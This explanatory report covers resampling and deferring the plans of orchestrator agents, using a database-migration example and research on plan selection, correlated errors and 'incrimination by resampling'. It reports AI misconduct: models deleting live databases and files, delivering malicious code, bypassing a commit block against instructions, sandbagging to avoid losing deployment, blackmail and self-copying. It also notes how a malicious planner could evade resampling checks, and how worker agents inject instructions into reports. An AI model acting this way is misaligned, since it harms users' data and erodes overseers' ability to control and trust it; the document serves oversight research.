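# Resampling and deferring the plans of orchestrator agents

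## What does an orchestrator decide, and what does it mean to resample or defer its plan?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task into subtasks, assigns them to other agents and decides when the task is done. Companies use orchestrators for work that is too large for one agent to handle well, such as a research question that needs many sources or a change to hundreds of code files. The other agents are usually language models with tools, and each typically sees only its own part of the task.

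If the orchestrator splits the task badly, the result will be wrong even if every other agent does its own part correctly. Someone who doubts a plan can resample, by asking the same model for another one, or defer, by letting a different planner decide. Both are fairly simple for a single action but harder for a plan, because other agents build on it and some of them may have finished their work by the time the doubt arises.

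### A plan as a graph of subtasks

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. An orchestrator might split the job into eight subtasks, each a unit of work for one agent. The times in this invented example are round numbers.

| Subtask | Minutes | Starts after |
|---|---|---|
| A. List the tables in the old database | 10 | – |
| B. Design the schema (the layout of the new database) | 20 | A |
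| C. Write the migration script that copies the records | 40 | B |
| D. Update the reports that draw on the database | 30 | B |
| E. Write tests | 20 | B |
| F. Do a trial run | 30 | C and E |
| G. Switch live traffic to the new database | 10 | F and D |
| H. Delete the old copy | 5 | G |

A dependency graph has an arrow from each subtask to the ones that use its result. The graph has no cycles, because a subtask cannot wait for its own result, which makes it a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) traces the approach to early systems such as HuggingGPT, which split a request into subtasks for specialised models and used the dependencies to set their order.

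The eight subtasks add up to 165 agent-minutes of work, but the job can finish sooner because C, D and E can run in parallel once the schema exists. The critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent subtasks measured in time, sets the earliest finish. Here it is A-B-C-F-G-H and takes 115 minutes. If C runs a minute late, the whole job does too, but D could run 40 minutes late without delaying the job.

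A plan contains more than the graph. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) separates how to split the task from which agents should work on each subtask and how they should do it. *OrchBench* (2026), a test of planning ability, holds the graph fixed and scores the assignments and the hand-overs between agents. If a plan gives B and C to different agents but never sends the schema from one to the other, the test records a missing transfer, even if the split itself is sensible.

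### The working loop

Once a plan exists, the orchestrator sends out the subtasks whose prerequisites are complete, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a market research system that does this in separate steps. A planner breaks the request into sub-questions and records the agent type, prerequisites, priority and criteria for a complete answer for each. A program runs the sub-questions that are ready, up to three at a time. A second model scores the answers for completeness, and a replanner retries sub-questions that got weak answers or adds new ones to fill gaps.

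In their worked example, the question is why service quality declined and how this affected profit. The first round completed two of five sub-questions, and those two answers stayed in place throughout. The replanner sent the other three back and added two more. After the second round, six of the seven were complete, which passed the system's 80% threshold, so it stopped and wrote its answer.

Some bad results can be fixed without a new plan. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes a system at the software company SAP in which a model reads each response and chooses to continue, retry with an amended message, or interrupt. In the database case, if the trial run fails because the migration script skips a column, retrying C is enough and the plan stands. If it fails because the schema can't store a customer's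 second address, C's agent can't fix the problem, so the orchestrator has to interrupt and go back to B.

After an interrupt, the SAP system first checks whether the plan needs to change, and then whether the current agents suffice. If so, it edits the graph and keeps the completed work. Otherwise, it searches for other agents and writes a full new plan, with the earlier results as background. These two responses are close to repair, which changes only the damaged part of a plan, and replanning, which makes a new plan from the current state without trying to keep the old one. Many authors call both "replanning", so it helps to check which one an experiment tested.

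### Plans made in advance and plans that grow

The market-research system starts from a complete plan and patches it. An orchestrator can instead leave parts of the plan open until the relevant results are in, as *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. Its planner looks at a subtask only when all the prerequisites are complete, and then either passes it on for execution or splits it further, into at most four parts.

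To answer one of their test questions, the planner first had to find who wrote a role-playing-game supplement. The first subtask returned four names, and the planner then wrote a second subtask to check which of the four had written a children's book in 2015. A variant that planned everything in advance did not have those names, so it had to search separately for children's authors with role-playing credits and then reconcile two lists of candidates. Both versions reached the right answer, but the plan written step by step needed four subtasks and the fixed plan needed five.

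Over 200 web-research questions, the growing version scored 92.0% and the variant that planned in advance scored 90.5%, a difference of three questions, which is too small to support a conclusion. The difference in time is more interesting, with the median falling from 30.02 to 25.23 minutes. Dhanyamraju and colleagues compared their plan-first system with ReAct, a common design in which a single model alternates between reasoning and acting with no plan in advance. In their simulated business scenarios, planning first generally led to fewer calls to the wrong agents, but ReAct more often found all the right ones when there were 200 agents to choose from. It is too early to call either approach better in general.

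The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) falls in between. It plans one milestone at a time, on the grounds that intermediate results can change where later subtasks begin and end. In Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the model Claude can work at either extreme, writing the whole plan as a script before any agent starts or deciding turn by turn what to assign next.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to check a plan. A person can read a script, and in its default command-line use Claude Code shows the planned phases and asks for approval before the run begins. A growing plan can't be reviewed in full beforehand. At minute 10 of the database job, it might contain only "design the schema", and the decision to delete the old copy would appear only near the end. The overseer would have to check each new piece as it came, while other agents were already at work.

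### Why a plan is harder to redo than an action

An action is a single step an agent takes within its subtask, such as running a search or a command. A plan-level decision is a choice of subtasks, their order, their instructions or who does them.

Suppose the agent working on A searches the company's files for mentions of customer tables, and the search looks incomplete. Running it again takes perhaps a minute. No other agent has used the result yet, so nothing else has to change.

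Now suppose the orchestrator told B's agent to allow one address per customer, and nobody notices the mistake until the trial run ends at minute 100. By then other agents have written the script, the reports and the tests around that schema. All of that work and everything still to come are now in doubt. The footprint of a changed subtask is that subtask plus every subtask that depends on it, directly or indirectly. B's footprint is the whole job except A.

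Redoing the file search takes little work partly because nothing has been built on it yet. If the agent misses a table and nobody notices, the gap passes into the schema and from there into everything else. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted faults early in a chain of stages and found that a hidden fault reached nearly all the later stages. This was partly built into the test, since each stage used the value from the stage before, and a single Claude agent played every part. The result still illustrates how a small mistake grows when later work builds on it.

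Some steps cannot simply be redone. Once G has switched live traffic, customers are changing records in the new database, and going back requires compensation, an action that reverses an earlier one as far as possible, such as a refund. H is worse, because without a backup nothing can compensate for deleting the old copy. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after confusing it with a test environment, and that backups restored only part of the data.

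### Resampling and deferral

Resampling means asking the same model again, from the same context, for a new plan. Let x be the planner's full input, including the request, the results so far and the list of available agents, and let π(p | x) be the probability that the planner responds with plan p. The first plan is one draw from this distribution, and resampling takes further draws with π and x unchanged. If the orchestrator adds a note about what went wrong, x changes, and the new plan is a revision rather than a resample.

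Resampling is useful only if the plans differ. Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Dhanyamraju and colleagues ran their planner at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, so resampling would mostly return the same plan. Getting varied plans from such a system would require a higher temperature.

People resample either to get a better plan, by drawing several and picking the best, or to learn something about the planner. Suppose a plan for the database job deletes the old copy right after the trial run, before live traffic has moved. If 18 of 20 further draws include the same early deletion, it looks like a tendency of the planner, and if none do, it looks more like chance. Using repeated draws as evidence about the planner is called incrimination by resampling.

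Deferral means letting another planner make the decision instead of the orchestrator. In the notation above, it replaces π and can leave x unchanged. The replacement is usually a trusted planner, which is a model, program or person relied on not to plan against the user. "Trusted" refers to intentions, not skill. A trusted planner may be less capable than the orchestrator, in which case deferral can lower the system's usefulness, the share of tasks it completes correctly. Deferral need not cover the whole plan. For example, a user who opens Claude Code's script before approving it and rewrites one step has taken over one plan-level decision and left the others to the model.

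Both measures come from research on overseeing models that may not be trustworthy. One open problem in this field, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), is how humans and weaker, relatively trusted systems can monitor smarter, untrusted ones.

### Error and bad intent

A plan can be untrustworthy because of error or bad intent. The planner may be trying to do what the user wants and getting it wrong, or the plan may serve an aim the user does not share. The plan itself often doesn't show which is the case. An orchestrator that schedules the deletion too early may have overlooked the need for a fallback, or it may intend for the records to be lost, and it could write the same plan either way.

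Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists errors that tend to occur, even without bad intent, when one agent both plans and executes a long task. Claude sometimes declares the job done too early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It favours its own findings when asked to judge them, and it gradually loses details of the original instructions.

Many errors also have little to do with the plan. Zhang and colleagues found that most of their replanner's corrections were retries of incomplete sub-questions, which they attributed more to tool failures and thin search results than to a poor initial split of the question. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who ran 11 repair jobs with an AI coding agent and told it to leave the original files alone. Ten jobs went smoothly, but in the last one the agent cleaned out an old test folder, followed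 links back to the live files and deleted 48,218 of those files. It then told the developer what it had done. The instructions were sound, and a better decision about the plan might not have helped, but a rule that every job starts with a backup would have.

Bad intent is harder to study, but it is a current concern. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation group METR published a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Singapore AISI points to controlled experiments in which models, under specific circumstances, attempted blackmail or tried to copy themselves out of their environment.

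Experiments on attacks against planning tend to place the attacker outside the orchestrator. In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) studied malicious worker agents that hide instructions in their reports so that the orchestrator will change the plan in the attacker's favour. Their defence makes a failing agent choose its reason from a fixed list instead of writing free text. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it blocked 92.3% of attacks, against 35.0% for Magentic-One, an orchestrator without such a defence. However, the setup assumes that the orchestrator and its planner are trustworthy, which is the assumption in question when someone considers deferral.

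Most of the available experiments on plans therefore concern error. Their results apply to bad intent only if a planner with bad aims produces bad plans in roughly the way an honest planner makes mistakes, and there is little reason to assume that. An honest mistake may well disappear when the plan is resampled, but a planner that aims to delete the records has a reason to schedule the early deletion every time, or to leave it out whenever it expects someone to compare the samples.

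## When does drawing several plans produce a better one?

Redrawing a plan is more likely to remove an honest mistake if the planner rarely makes that mistake. If the planner usually includes a backup step but left it out this time, the next draft will probably include it. But if it leaves the step out nine times in ten, the next few drafts may all omit it too.

Resampling is easiest before the orchestrator has dispatched any subtask, because no agent has built on the plan yet. The overseer, a person or a program, draws k plans from the same context, compares them and selects one for the orchestrator to dispatch.

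Suppose the overseer of the database job draws four plans. Two of them delete the old copy before live traffic has moved, and a third never sends the schema to the agent that writes the tests. The fourth has neither fault. Drafting four plans takes little time compared with the job's 165 agent-minutes, and the drafting can be done in parallel. But the extra drafts help only if the overseer then picks the fourth plan.

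### The formula for independent draws

A plan is sound if the job succeeds whenever every agent does its own part correctly. If each draw is unsound with probability p, independently of the others, then all k draws are unsound with probability p^k, and at least one is sound with probability 1 - p^k. For p = 0.42 and four draws, this is about 97%.

That is too hopeful when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a planner fails with probability 0.1 on 60% of its tasks and 0.9 on the other 40%. Its average failure rate is still 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. But the share of tasks on which four draws all fail is

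0.6 × 0.1^4 + 0.4 × 0.9^4 ≈ 0.26,

whereas 0.42^4 is only about 0.03. Nearly all of these failures fall on the hard tasks, where even ten draws would all fail about a third of the time.

The draws in this example are still independent on any given task. The mistake is to average p over the tasks before raising it to the power k. When p varies between tasks, the true rate of joint failure is higher than this calculation gives. For two draws, the difference is exactly the variance of p.

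A bad first plan is also evidence that the task is hard. In the example, 86% of failed first draws come from hard tasks, so a second draw after a failure fails about 79% of the time, compared with 42% for a first draw. The expected gain from resampling only after finding a fault is therefore smaller than the planner's average failure rate suggests.

### Chance failures and repeated failures

In *LLM-BabyBench*, Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) drew three plans from each of seven models for each of 320 navigation problems. Each prompt described a grid in words, including the position of every object, and the model had to write out all the moves to a red ball before any were run. A program then ran each plan to check whether it worked. The table shows the four strongest models. Its last column gives the cube of the failure rate for a single draw, which is how often all three plans would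 fail if every problem were equally hard.

| Model | One draw works | At least one of three works | All three fail | All three fail, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2% | 85.9% | 14.1% | 1.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 74.9% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 84.7% | 15.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 48.1% | 51.9% | 32.0% |

Opus 4.6 succeeded on some draws and failed on others for fewer than one problem in five, compared with 43.5% of problems for Kimi-K2.5. Kimi was slightly behind Opus on the first draw but well ahead with more draws, so the planner with the best first draft isn't always the one that gains most from redrawing. Part of Kimi's gain may have little to do with planning, because 28 of its 240 attempts on the largest grids returned no answer, and Malek and colleagues counted these as failures.

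The repeated failures probably come from how the two Claude models search for a route. In their written working, they propose two straight runs joined by a turn, check for obstacles, shift the route by a row or column if something is in the way, and stop at the first route that looks clear. Some grids have no clear route of that shape, so a redraw that follows the same procedure will usually fail there too.

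In another of the benchmark's tasks, which is closer to an orchestrator's work, the model had to break a mission into subgoals, such as opening a door or picking up a key, for a bot to carry out exactly as written. On missions with five or six subgoals, Kimi's success rate rose from 58.9% with one draw to 86.7% with three. No model produced a working plan in three draws for any of the 19 missions with ten or more subgoals.

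The long plans failed mostly because they left out steps, such as opening doors along the way. The test also required plans to follow some of the bot's conventions that a model had little reason to guess. When the bot could add missing steps itself, at least one of Opus 4.6's three drafts led to success on 94.7% of the longest missions. The drafts had the right goal, and filling in their missing steps helped far more than drawing new plans.

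### Recognising the sound plan

All the three-draw figures above count a problem as solved if any of the three plans works, but a user still has to find out which one does. Picking at random from k plans is no better than drawing one, so the benefit of extra draws depends entirely on the selector, the person or program that chooses between the plans.

In the example with easy and hard tasks, a single draw is sound 58% of the time, and at least one of four draws is sound about 74% of the time. If the selector picks a sound plan in 79% of the cases where there is one, drawing four plans does no better than drawing one.

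Heuillet and Peddiraju (2026), in *CIPHER*, tested selectors on plans that no agent had yet carried out. Their data-science agent writes ten plans for analysing a dataset, selects three or five, executes those in parallel and has a model combine the results. They compared random selection with three alternatives on 357 tasks, using two underlying models:

- Choosing the plans whose texts differed most from each other gained 0.44 percentage points over random choice.
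- Grouping similar plans and taking one from each group gained 0.15 points.
- Having a language model read all ten plans and choose the most promising gained 0.12 points.

Even the largest of these gains is too small to distinguish clearly from zero. The design may understate how much a good selector can help, since the agent executes several plans and one poor choice among five does limited harm. Still, it is discouraging that a model that saw all ten plans did hardly better than chance.

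Executing more plans helped much more on questions with a definite answer than on open-ended ones. With Claude 4.5 Haiku and a single planning prompt, going from three executed plans to five raised average accuracy on questions with a definite answer from 63.5% to 72.1%, but made no clear difference on open-ended questions. Unlike the selectors, the model that combined the results had access to what each plan had led to.

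Drawing the plans from two differently worded prompts gained 3.36 points overall, again almost entirely on questions with a definite answer. The gain may have come from the second prompt being better rather than from more varied plans. The second prompt also imposed a fixed structure on the plan, and with Claude 4.5 Haiku the two-prompt plans for these questions were slightly more alike than the single-prompt ones.

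In *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Path Plan Aggregation* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2025), a planner writes short plans for a maths or science problem, and another copy of the model solves the problem once under each plan. A trained scorer picks one of the solutions only after all of them are finished. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three solutions per problem.

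| Source of the three solutions | Majority vote | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| One plan, used three times | – | 54.2% |
| Three plans from separate calls | – | 54.2% |
| Three plans from one call | 47.8% | 58.4% |

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, three separately drawn plans did no better than one plan used three times. Writing three plans in a single call, which is not strictly resampling, did help, perhaps because the planner could avoid approaches it had already listed. About half of that advantage comes from AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Heuillet and Peddiraju also showed the planner its earlier plans, but gained only 0.19 points. Unlike theirs, Xiong and colleagues' planner had been trained to write useful sets of plans.

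The choice of selector mattered more than the planning method. With the same three jointly written plans, the trained scorer beat majority voting by 10.6 points. Voting would be even harder to use on plans than on answers, because two sound plans for the same job can differ in nearly every subtask.

Whether a plan is sound also depends on which agents will carry it out. Xiong and colleagues gave identical plans from GPT-5.6 Sol to a small and a larger Qwen model, and the larger one benefited more. The small model made errors in intermediate calculations and didn't always follow the plan's conditions. A selector that ignores the agents' abilities could pick a plan too difficult for them.

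The selector may also overlook the same problems as the planner. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used strong models to mark other models' answers. The judges scored weaker models too highly, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer itself. In the database job, if neither the planner nor the selector considers customers with two addresses, the selector has no reason to prefer the one draft that does. A program can catch some faults without this problem. For example, it is easy to write a check that rejects any plan that puts the deletion before the switch.

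Drawing several plans may help because checking a plan can be easier than writing one. In navigation tests by Malek and colleagues, Opus 4.6 correctly worked out where a sequence of 26 or more moves would end in 77% of trials, but wrote a valid plan for only 48% of problems that needed 21 to 30 moves. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different grids, but it suggests that a model could reject many of its own bad plans by working through them, at least in a world with simple and fully known rules. An orchestrator, by contrast, usually has to plan without knowing what its agents will find.

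### Selecting at each turn instead

A system can choose between candidate actions as it works, instead of between whole plans. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on 89 tasks in a computer terminal in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. At each turn, one model proposed N actions, a stronger model picked one, and only that action ran.

K2-Horizon, the better of the two proposing models, succeeded in 73.3% of attempts without selection, 77.9% with four candidates and 76.7% with eight. For the smaller Qwen3.6, the figures were 47.5%, 52.8% and 55.2%. Two candidates gave results close to those without selection. With selection, the agents needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because the selector tended to favour actions that edited or tested something over those that only read files. Even so, the models together wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text as a single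 agent.

A selector has more information in this setting. By turn 30 it has seen the results of 29 earlier actions, whereas someone comparing plans before dispatch has only the plans. The selector can also correct a poor choice at the next turn. But good actions can't make up for a bad split. If the orchestrator has told B's agent to allow one address per customer, choosing the best action at every turn will produce a well-made schema that still allows only one address per customer.

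The selectors in this experiment were also much more capable than the models they supervised. One of them, Kimi-K3, solves about 88% of the same tasks on its own in public tests. Someone who has such a model and trusts it could have it do the whole task.

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) compared selection at each step with selection among complete runs, using GPT-4.1 on 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. A single run answered 55.8% correctly. Choosing among four candidates at each step raised this to 58.8%, and choosing among four complete runs raised it to 63.0%. On the 26 hardest questions, choosing at each step did better than choosing among complete runs, but only by two questions.

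Accuracy when choosing among complete runs also depended on the selector. At least one of four runs was right on 69.1% of questions. Majority voting reached 56.8%, scoring each answer separately reached 59.4%, and comparing the answers side by side reached 63.0%. The best method therefore captured roughly half of the possible gain. Repeating the whole run is practical for a research question, but not for a task like migrating a live database.

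Selecting once per subtask is a compromise between the two. Xiong and colleagues built maths problems, each with a ready-made split into two, three or five subtasks. Choosing among three solutions to the whole problem produced correct final answers 82.0% of the time. Choosing among three solutions to each subtask raised this to 88.3% but generated nearly twice as much output. But only the second method received the split, so some of the gain may come from the split itself.

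### Errors that draws and models share

If redraws keep failing in the same way, the natural next step is to ask a different model. This helps more the less the two models' errors overlap. The best measurements of that overlap come from question answering, so they are only indirect evidence about plans.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič analyzed 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varies from draw to draw. The errors of two draws from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for draws from two different models.

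When errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging N answers reduces error as much as averaging N / (1 + (N - 1)ρ) independent ones. By this measure, thirty draws from one model count as 1.10 independent draws, and thirty answers from different models would count as 1.65. The correlation arises for the same reason as in the example with easy and hard tasks. The draws on any one question were practically independent, but each model was reliably wrong on some questions and reliably close on others.

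Averaging thirty draws reduced the error by 1.7% for the typical model. If the draws had not shared a common error, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers more than four times as spread out but changed the error of their average by at most about 1%. Raising the temperature may likewise give an overseer more varied plans that all contain the same underlying mistake.

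These figures probably exaggerate the problem for planning. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the answers, whereas an overseer who can recognise a sound plan needs only one among those drawn. Their 15 models were also fairly small and ran without extended reasoning.

Larger models share errors too. Kim and colleagues compared every pair of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

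*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found a stronger version of this pattern. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

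A draw from a different model still adds more that is new than another draw from the same model. When the OPPO team replaced three of four GPT-4.1 runs with runs of other models, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 69.1% to 74.6%, even though each of the other models was weaker than GPT-4.1. The gain is harder to keep without a good selector. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own draws, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried clearly beat the most accurate model.

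In the earlier example, four draws from the first planner all fail 66% of the time on the hard tasks. If two of the four come instead from a second planner that fails only half the time on those tasks, independently of the first, all four fail about 20% of the time. If the second planner fails on those tasks as often as the first, the figure stays at 66%. So when the same fault keeps appearing in redraws, trying a different model is probably better than drawing a fifth plan from the same one, provided that the new model is about as capable and the overseer has some way to check its plan besides asking either model.

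## What does disagreement between sampled plans reveal about the planner?

A fault that recurs across resampled plans makes resampling less likely to produce a better plan, but it is also evidence about the planner. Suppose the orchestrator of the database job proposes to delete the old copy before anyone has checked the trial run. If several of ten resampled plans do the same, the planner may tend to delete early.

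The task itself may also call for deleting early. If the request mentions that the lease on the old server ends tonight, a careful planner might do so too. The overseer can check by giving the same request to other planners and measuring how often they delete early. Incrimination by resampling compares the suspect planner's rate with this reference rate.

### Counting draws against a reference rate

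Suppose reference planners delete early in 2% of their plans. If the suspect planner had the same rate, the chance of seeing three or more early deletions (X) in ten independent redraws would be

P(X ≥ 3) = 1 - 0.98^10 - 10 × 0.02 × 0.98^9 - 45 × 0.02^2 × 0.98^8 ≈ 0.0009.

Three in ten is therefore strong evidence that this planner deletes early more often than the other planners do. The count has to exclude the plan that raised the suspicion, because the overseer started redrawing only after seeing the deletion in it.

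The 0.0009 is the chance of the result if the planner is ordinary, not the chance that the planner is ordinary. Suppose one in 1,000 suspect planners deletes early in half its plans, and the other 999 do so in 2% of theirs. The first has about a 95% chance of deleting early in at least three of ten plans, but about one of the other 999 will also do so by luck. So a planner that reaches this threshold is about as likely to be ordinary as not.

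Finding no problem in ten redrawn plans is only weak evidence that the planner rarely produces one. If a fraction r of its plans have the problem, all ten redraws will be clean with probability (1 - r)^10. That probability falls to 5% when r is about 26%, so ten clean redraws rule out only rates above that at 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 2% would take 149 clean redraws.

The reference rate is also an estimate. If the 2% comes from one early deletion in 50 reference plans, the true rate could be as high as 9%, and at that rate an ordinary planner would produce three or more early deletions in ten plans about 5% of the time. Deciding what to count before drawing the plans also matters, because an overseer who checks 50 unrelated features in this way has about a 4% chance of finding at least one that passes by luck.

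The calculation assumes that the redraws are independent, but sampling settings can break this assumption. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found that one service running Gemini 3 Pro produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs, even at a temperature of 0.7. The runs varied only after Mehta changed a second setting. Ten copies of one plan count as a single draw, so it helps to check that harmless details, such as the wording, differ between redraws.

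### Choosing the reference planners

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models on the same 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
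| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out whichever models it is compared with. Opus 4.8 stands out only in some comparisons, since its 8% is high next to Opus 5 but ordinary next to GPT-5.6 Sol.

A low reference rate doesn't always mean the reference planner is careful. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, so their rates could be higher in real use. For the database job, the best reference planners would be about as capable as the suspect and would see the same request, results and list of agents.

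A high reference rate doesn't show that a feature is right, either. Different models share many errors, so they may all delete early for the same bad reason.

The cause can also be a detail of the input. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle on surveillance in 65% of runs, but never did so after the researchers replaced the contents of one file with mundane text. Plain resampling would not have revealed this, because it leaves the input unchanged. If the overseer removes the note about the server lease and the early deletion disappears, the note probably caused it.

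### Deciding whether two drafts contain the same plan

To count early deletions, the overseer has to recognise one however the planner words it. The same plan could appear as a list, a checklist, pseudocode or a narrative, all formats that *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compared.

Comparing texts directly would show disagreement almost everywhere. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The sequences of tools the models used had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

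The details that the agents passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, had an average similarity of 0.69. Variation in these details had no clear link with failure, unlike variation in the tools themselves. The agents succeeded 90.2% of the time where their tool sequences were most consistent, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Ignoring details would still be unwise in a job like the database migration. The deletion that Antipov reported was a disaster only because the database was the live one.

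A more reliable method is to turn each draft into a dependency graph, as *GNNVerifier* (2026) does for plans made of tool calls. The overseer can then compare the subtasks, their order and the permissions each agent receives.

Matching subtasks takes some judgement, because one planner's single step may be three steps in another's plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) uses a language model to match generated steps to human-written ones, labelling full matches, partial matches and missing steps. *IntentCUA* (2026) scores how similar steps are in meaning. It planned each of 286 cases five times and counted a part of the plan as stable only if its steps scored above 0.93 in every comparison. A measure like this could miss the difference between "archive the old copy" and "delete the old copy", which have similar wording but different consequences.

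A comparison of two plans also has to account for repeated steps. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) pairs each action with at most one action in the other plan, so a plan that makes one backup doesn't fully match a plan that makes two.

Order is hard to compare because only some changes in order matter. Suppose the original plan is A-B-C-D-E-F-G-H. One variant writes the tests before updating the reports (A-B-C-E-D-F-G-H), which is harmless because D and E don't depend on each other. Another deletes the old copy before the trial run (A-B-C-D-E-H-F-G). Comparing the sets of subtasks shows no difference between the three plans. Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, puts both variants two edits away from the original. The dependency graph separates them correctly, because the first variant keeps every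 dependency and the second drops the deletion's dependency on the trial run.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tried scores based on sets and on edit distance, and also had a language model judge whether two complete runs had reached the same outcome. They checked its judgements on 1,365 pairs of runs against the final state of a database. Of the pairs it labelled equivalent, 88% were, and it correctly labelled 93% of all the equivalent pairs. But its instructions allowed for differences in the order of steps, so it might well label the plan with the early deletion equivalent to the other, because both end with a working new database and no old copy if the migration goes smoothly.

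Two plans with identical graphs can still differ in permissions. One might give only H's agent the right to delete, while the other gives it to every agent from the start. The agent working on the migration script could accidentally delete the old copy only under the second plan.

For incrimination, the overseer only needs to know whether each draft contains the suspect feature, not whether two whole plans are equivalent. Once the drafts are represented as graphs, a program can check whether the deletion waits for the trial run.

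### Why a habit doesn't prove intent

Suppose six of ten resampled plans delete early and the reference planners' plans almost never do. The planner tends to delete early, but the cause might be a mistaken assumption that the trial run reports its own errors, so nobody needs to check the result. If a mistaken planner and a malicious one both delete early in 60% of their plans, no number of resampled plans can tell them apart, because any given count of early deletions is as likely from one as from the other.

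*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating model behaviour, lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a plausible benign explanation. In one, Gemini 3 Pro had instructions to use only a particular tool and broke them when that tool was corrupted. It stopped breaking them once they covered what to do if the tool failed.

Working out a model's motive takes experiments that change the situation. In another case from the post, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a code library, but existing errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs it bypassed the block, against its instructions. The rate fell when the researchers gave it fewer errors to fix. When they described the situation as someone else's, the model never advised leaving the errors alone. Both results suggest that it was avoiding work rather than misunderstanding the task. The researchers found no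 sign that it tried to hide the workaround, although they couldn't rule out that it suspected it was being tested. The related paper *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between several independent experiments, because the true motive isn't known and the answer can't be checked against it.

Even with such experiments, researchers can disagree. *Why Did My Model Do That?* also examined an arithmetic test in which a high score would stop the model's deployment. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did badly on purpose, and the post attributed this to confusion about what the user wanted, since removing confusing parts of the setup removed the behaviour. A researcher from an earlier study of o3 objected that the model underperformed deliberately when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when a high score had other consequences. The researcher also argued that some change to the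 setup can make almost any misbehaviour disappear. The post's researchers conceded that they had overstated their conclusion about o3.

The motive a planner states in its written reasoning may have little to do with its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a scenario where the models sometimes used blackmail. They cut the models' reasoning at individual sentences and resampled the rest 100 times from each point. Removing statements about self-preservation hardly affected the decision to blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

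Clean redraws can't show that a planner has good intent either. A planner that deliberately sabotages one plan in 50 has the same 2% rate as the honest reference planners, and ten redraws from it will all be clean about 82% of the time.

### Agreement as a sign of success

Often the overseer just wants to know whether the plan is likely to fail, and can check how much repeated draws agree. Mehta tested agreement as a signal in 8,000 runs, in which four models each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions required facts from several documents, and the agent could search, open a document or give its answer.

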